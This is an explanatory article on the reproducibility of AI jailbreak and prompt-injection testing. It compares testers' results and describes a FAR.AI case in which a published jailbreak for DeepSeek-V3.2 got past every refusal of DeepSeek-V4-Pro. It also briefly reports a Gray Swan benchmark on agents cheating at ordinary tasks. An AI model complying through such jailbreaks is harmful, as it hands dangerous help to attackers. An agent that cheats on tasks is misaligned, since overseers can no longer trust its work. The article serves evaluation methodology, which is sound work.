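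A repeated test can give a different result even if nothing has changed, because models' outputs are partly random. If a tester sends 200 independent attacks, each with a 5% chance of success, and then sends them all again, the two measured success rates will differ by no more than about four percentage points in 95% of such pairs. A repeat that gives 8% instead of 5% is therefore not a failed replication.

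Testers also change their own tools. Franco's switch from three graders to five, for example, lowered Fable 5's rate. F5 Labs gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in July, but its August article lists it at 70.28 without explaining the difference (F5 Labs, 2026). The model or the test may have changed, or the figures may come from different scores, since F5 publishes two.

A benchmark's contents can change while its publisher and purpose stay the same. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's report for Mythos Preview, gives that model a one-attempt attack success rate of 0.1% on an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. Fable 5 had a rate of 0.6% on Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark. The two benchmarks used different attacks, so the higher rate doesn't show that Fable 5, the newer model, was easier to hijack. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model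 as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

### Secret attacks and missing details

Testers withhold working attacks so that criminals can't use them. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. Items can't be kept fully private when testing closed models, because the tester has to send every prompt to the developer's servers. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, refused to use its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

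A developer that keeps a prompt doesn't necessarily train on it, but an outsider can't easily verify what the developer does with it. This problem is worse for red-teamers than for the ARC Prize Foundation, because a developer has a good safety reason to study attacks and block them. A private set of attacks may therefore give a clean measurement of a developer's safeguards only once.

Other gaps are avoidable. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, tracks more than 400 papers on jailbreaks and related attacks. Its *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* reports that the company regularly can't reproduce a published rate without reconstructing details the paper left out.

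Even a detailed report can leave a definition unclear. Timm and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in one passage as an attack that works on more than 75% of a domain's goals, and in another as one that works on at least 75%. With 72 goals, an attack that succeeds on 54 scores exactly 75%, so it is universal only under the second definition. This probably affects few of FAR.AI's results, but a second tester would have to ask which definition the team used.

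### Several testers on the same developers' models

Between June and November 2026, several testers published results for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Secondary reports can make it unclear which model a tester used. For example, Digital Applied (2026) lists a prompt injection rate of 0.41% under Fable 5. Anthropic measured that rate on Mythos 5 but treats it as applying to both models. In the table, a dash means the tester did not publish that detail alongside the figure.

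| Test | Target | Attacks | Budget | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card, June, as given by Digital Applied | Mythos 5 as a coding agent, safeguards on | Adaptive prompt injection | 200 attempts per scenario, rate per attempt | — | 0.41% |
| *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, June | Fable 5 through a hosted API gateway | Adaptive tree search | One search per goal, up to three levels deep | Three models, two votes needed | 6.1% |
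| Timm and colleagues, July | Developers' APIs, chat only | 1,000 random static jailbreaks | Three stages, up to 72 goals per domain | GPT-5.4 mini, three scores | Universal jailbreaks: Fable 5, 0; GPT-5.6 Sol, 0; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18; Grok 4.5, 63 |
| F5 Labs, August | Fable 5 with the retrained cyber classifier; Grok 4.5 | — | — | — | Security score, higher is better: Fable 5, 98.01; Grok 4.5, 45.20 |
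| OpenAI, September | The model's trained refusals | Cyber jailbreaks | — | — | Not refused: GPT-6 Astra, 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 41% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's September card | AI agents, with classifiers on for Claude | Indirect prompt injection | 15 attempts | — | Fable 5, 6.5%; Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% |
| Gray Swan's tracker, November | Newly released models | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | One attempt | — | Chemical and biological: GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% and 2.9%; Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% and 6.2% |

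The results for Fable 5 can't be meaningfully averaged because each one measures something different. Identical figures can also measure different things. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, and Gray Swan also reported 8.5% for it in a prompt injection test with 15 attempts. The match is a coincidence, so neither result confirms the other.

The ranking of developers is more consistent. FAR.AI and F5 Labs both ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, in F5's case out of 31 models. In July, FAR.AI found OpenAI's model harder to break than Google's, and in November, Gray Swan found the same for newer models. Gemini 4 Neon's attack success rate was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical misuse and about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological misuse.

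Gray Swan's test of whether agents cheat on ordinary tasks involves no attacks, but it produces a similar ranking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates.

This agreement can help a buyer avoid the weakest models, but it is weaker evidence than several independent confirmations would be, because testers draw on many of the same public jailbreaks. A developer that blocks those will do well in several rankings at once. Only FAR.AI's row compares all four developers. The rankings are also little help in telling the strongest models apart. FAR.AI couldn't separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, and F5 put the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.61 points behind Fable 5.

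A different kind of attack can reverse the usual ranking of models. F5's August article describes research by Ying Su and colleagues on attacks that distort a model's moral judgment instead of bypassing its refusals. These attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on the small Llama 3.1 8B and 91.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are older, but the result is a good reason not to treat a jailbreak ranking as a general safety ranking.

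Two July results on biology seem to conflict more directly. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with attack success rates of up to 88%. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models it tested. Both could be right, because FAR.AI counted only static attacks that worked on most goals, and its grader often missed successes in biology. Each team would have to grade the other's transcripts to find out how much of the gap is due to the attacks and how much to the grading.

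### The DeepSeek jailbreak that carried over

A jailbreak can keep working after the model changes. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The team then tried a jailbreak written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on every request without any changes.

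Two further attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time, and across all three attacks, success rates in individual domains ranged from 98% to 100%. The published jailbreak took about 15 minutes of work, and the other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model also did nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the attacks made it comply without much loss of ability.

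The jump from 0% to 100% is too large for luck or differences in grading to explain, which makes this one of the more convincing results about any frontier model's safeguards. However, the post omits the attempt budget, the grader and the number of requests, which readers shouldn't have to infer. If each request counted once, a rate of 99.6% implies at least 223 requests. One failure in 250 would fit, for example.

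DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually easy to retest because anyone can download the model and keep that exact version. But FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own API, so a repeat on a private copy would be close to the original test but not identical. The model's name also covers more than one version. FAR.AI's rates are for the May version, while Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* describes a later release, V4-Pro-0813, which refused none of 840 security tasks. F5 Labs wrote in August that the old jailbreak still worked, but it didn't describe a new test.

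### Checking a result without spreading the attack

FAR.AI discloses weaknesses to developers when they can fix them, and shares more widely those that remain unpatched or can't be patched. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model after people have downloaded them. Keeping quiet about a jailbreak that is already on social media would protect few people, while a company about to build on the model would want to know about it.

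For closed models, a tester can publish the rate and give the full transcripts only to developers and government institutes. FAR.AI gave the affected developers unredacted transcripts and let frontier companies check the unredacted report for factual errors before publication. A government institute with the transcripts can regrade every response even after the model has changed. The transcripts should record which model wrote each answer, to avoid disputes like the one over Pliny's outputs. But regrading can't reveal runs that the tester left out. Developers also have an interest in finding mistakes that made their models look bad.

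FAR.AI also offers the unredacted report on request to government bodies, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Applicants state their name, organisation and intended use. This keeps the attacks away from most criminals while letting some outsiders check the work. But FAR.AI decides who counts as "established", and a capable newcomer might not qualify. A tester could reduce this problem by letting someone else judge the applications.

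Hiding which model produced which result prevents almost all checking. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce feasible attack plans in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO randomly assigned each platform a letter and one of two scenarios, and its public summary gives the results by letter. The public learns the important fact that all four failed, but no second tester can check the result for a particular product. The lettered results can't be ranked fairly either, because the platforms didn't all face the same scenario.

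Developers could keep a dated copy of each model and its classifiers for approved testers, perhaps for a year, while the public product still gets every fix. This would cost the developer money, and the old copy would need careful protection, but testers could then tell a real improvement from a change in method. Testers can also keep dated records of their own results. Artificial Analysis, for example, keeps its launch article as a record of the scores on that date and publishes current scores on a separate page.

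**A second tester.** The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm developers' safety claims. Suppose one tester reports 12 successes in 200 attacks, and a second gets only 3 with the same attacks. The second tester should first grade the original responses. If it also counts 12, the model, its settings or chance must explain the difference. If it counts 3, the grading explains it. A second tester who uses new attacks can learn whether the model resists that kind of attack in general, which is more useful to buyers, but can't tell whether the first count was right.

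Before testing, a team can deposit its goals, attempt budget, grading rules and planned comparisons with an independent body. It can't then drop a bad run unnoticed or choose the pass mark that gives the most favourable result. The pass mark can change a ranking, as it did in Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, which depended on how many graders had to agree. For static attacks, the team can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the attack file. Anyone who later receives the file can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed, but the hash doesn't reveal the attacks. Human experts can't write their attacks in advance, so their plan should instead fix the goals, the hours and the conditions for stopping.

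### A worked reporting sheet

Promptfoo lists nine questions to ask about any attack success rate. They cover the unit of counting, the number of tries, early stopping, model settings, the choice of prompts, the policy used to define harm, the grader, the method of averaging and the rate without a jailbreak. The list is sensible, though the company sells tools for running such tests.

The method of averaging is easy to overlook. If attacks succeed on 10 of 100 cyber goals and 5 of 10 chemical goals, the pooled rate is 15 out of 110, or 13.6%, while the average of the two domains' rates is 30%.

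This sheet gives answers to the nine questions for an invented test, and adds the items a second tester would need to repeat it. The tester, Harbour Lab, and the model, Larch 2, are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Attacks got harmful help on 16 of 200 goals (8.0%) within five attempts per goal |
| Version and dates | Larch 2, release of October 5, 2026; tested October 12–16 through the developer's API |
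| Safeguards | Default classifiers on; blocked requests counted as failures; fallback to other models off; developer agreed not to ban the account, so account bans not tested |
| Settings | High reasoning; default randomness; no system prompt or tools; output limit of 32,000 tokens |
| Goals | 200 cyber requests that break the developer's usage policy of September 1; two experts reviewed each; 20 published as examples |
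| Rate without a jailbreak | 0 of 200, one attempt each |
| Attacks | Automated and adaptive, single-turn; attacking model and its instructions available on request |
| Budget | Five attempts per goal, all used even after a success; 1,000 attempts in total |
| Grader | One model with a written rubric; a success requires specific, usable help; accuracy not checked |
| Grader error | People read all 31 responses marked as successes and rejected 7; they found no missed successes in a random 150 of the other 969, so up to about 2% of those (19 responses) could be real successes |
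| Counts | 24 confirmed successes in 1,000 attempts (2.4%), spread over 16 goals |
| Averaging | One domain; every goal has equal weight |
| Interval | 95% Wilson interval for the share of goals: 5.0% to 12.6%; does not allow for successes the grader missed |
| Effort | Median of three attempts to the first success on the 16 goals; $480 in API charges, or $30 per goal broken |
| Funding | Foundation grant; developer supplied free API access and could delay publication by up to 30 days, but not prevent it |
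| Registration | Goals, budget and grading rules deposited October 8; no later changes |
| Checking | Full transcripts given to the developer and a government institute; a second lab regraded all 31 marked responses and confirmed the same 24 |
| Developer's response | Accepts 14 of the 16 broken goals and considers the other two permitted work, which would make the rate 7.0%; reports a classifier update on November 2, which Harbour Lab has not tested |
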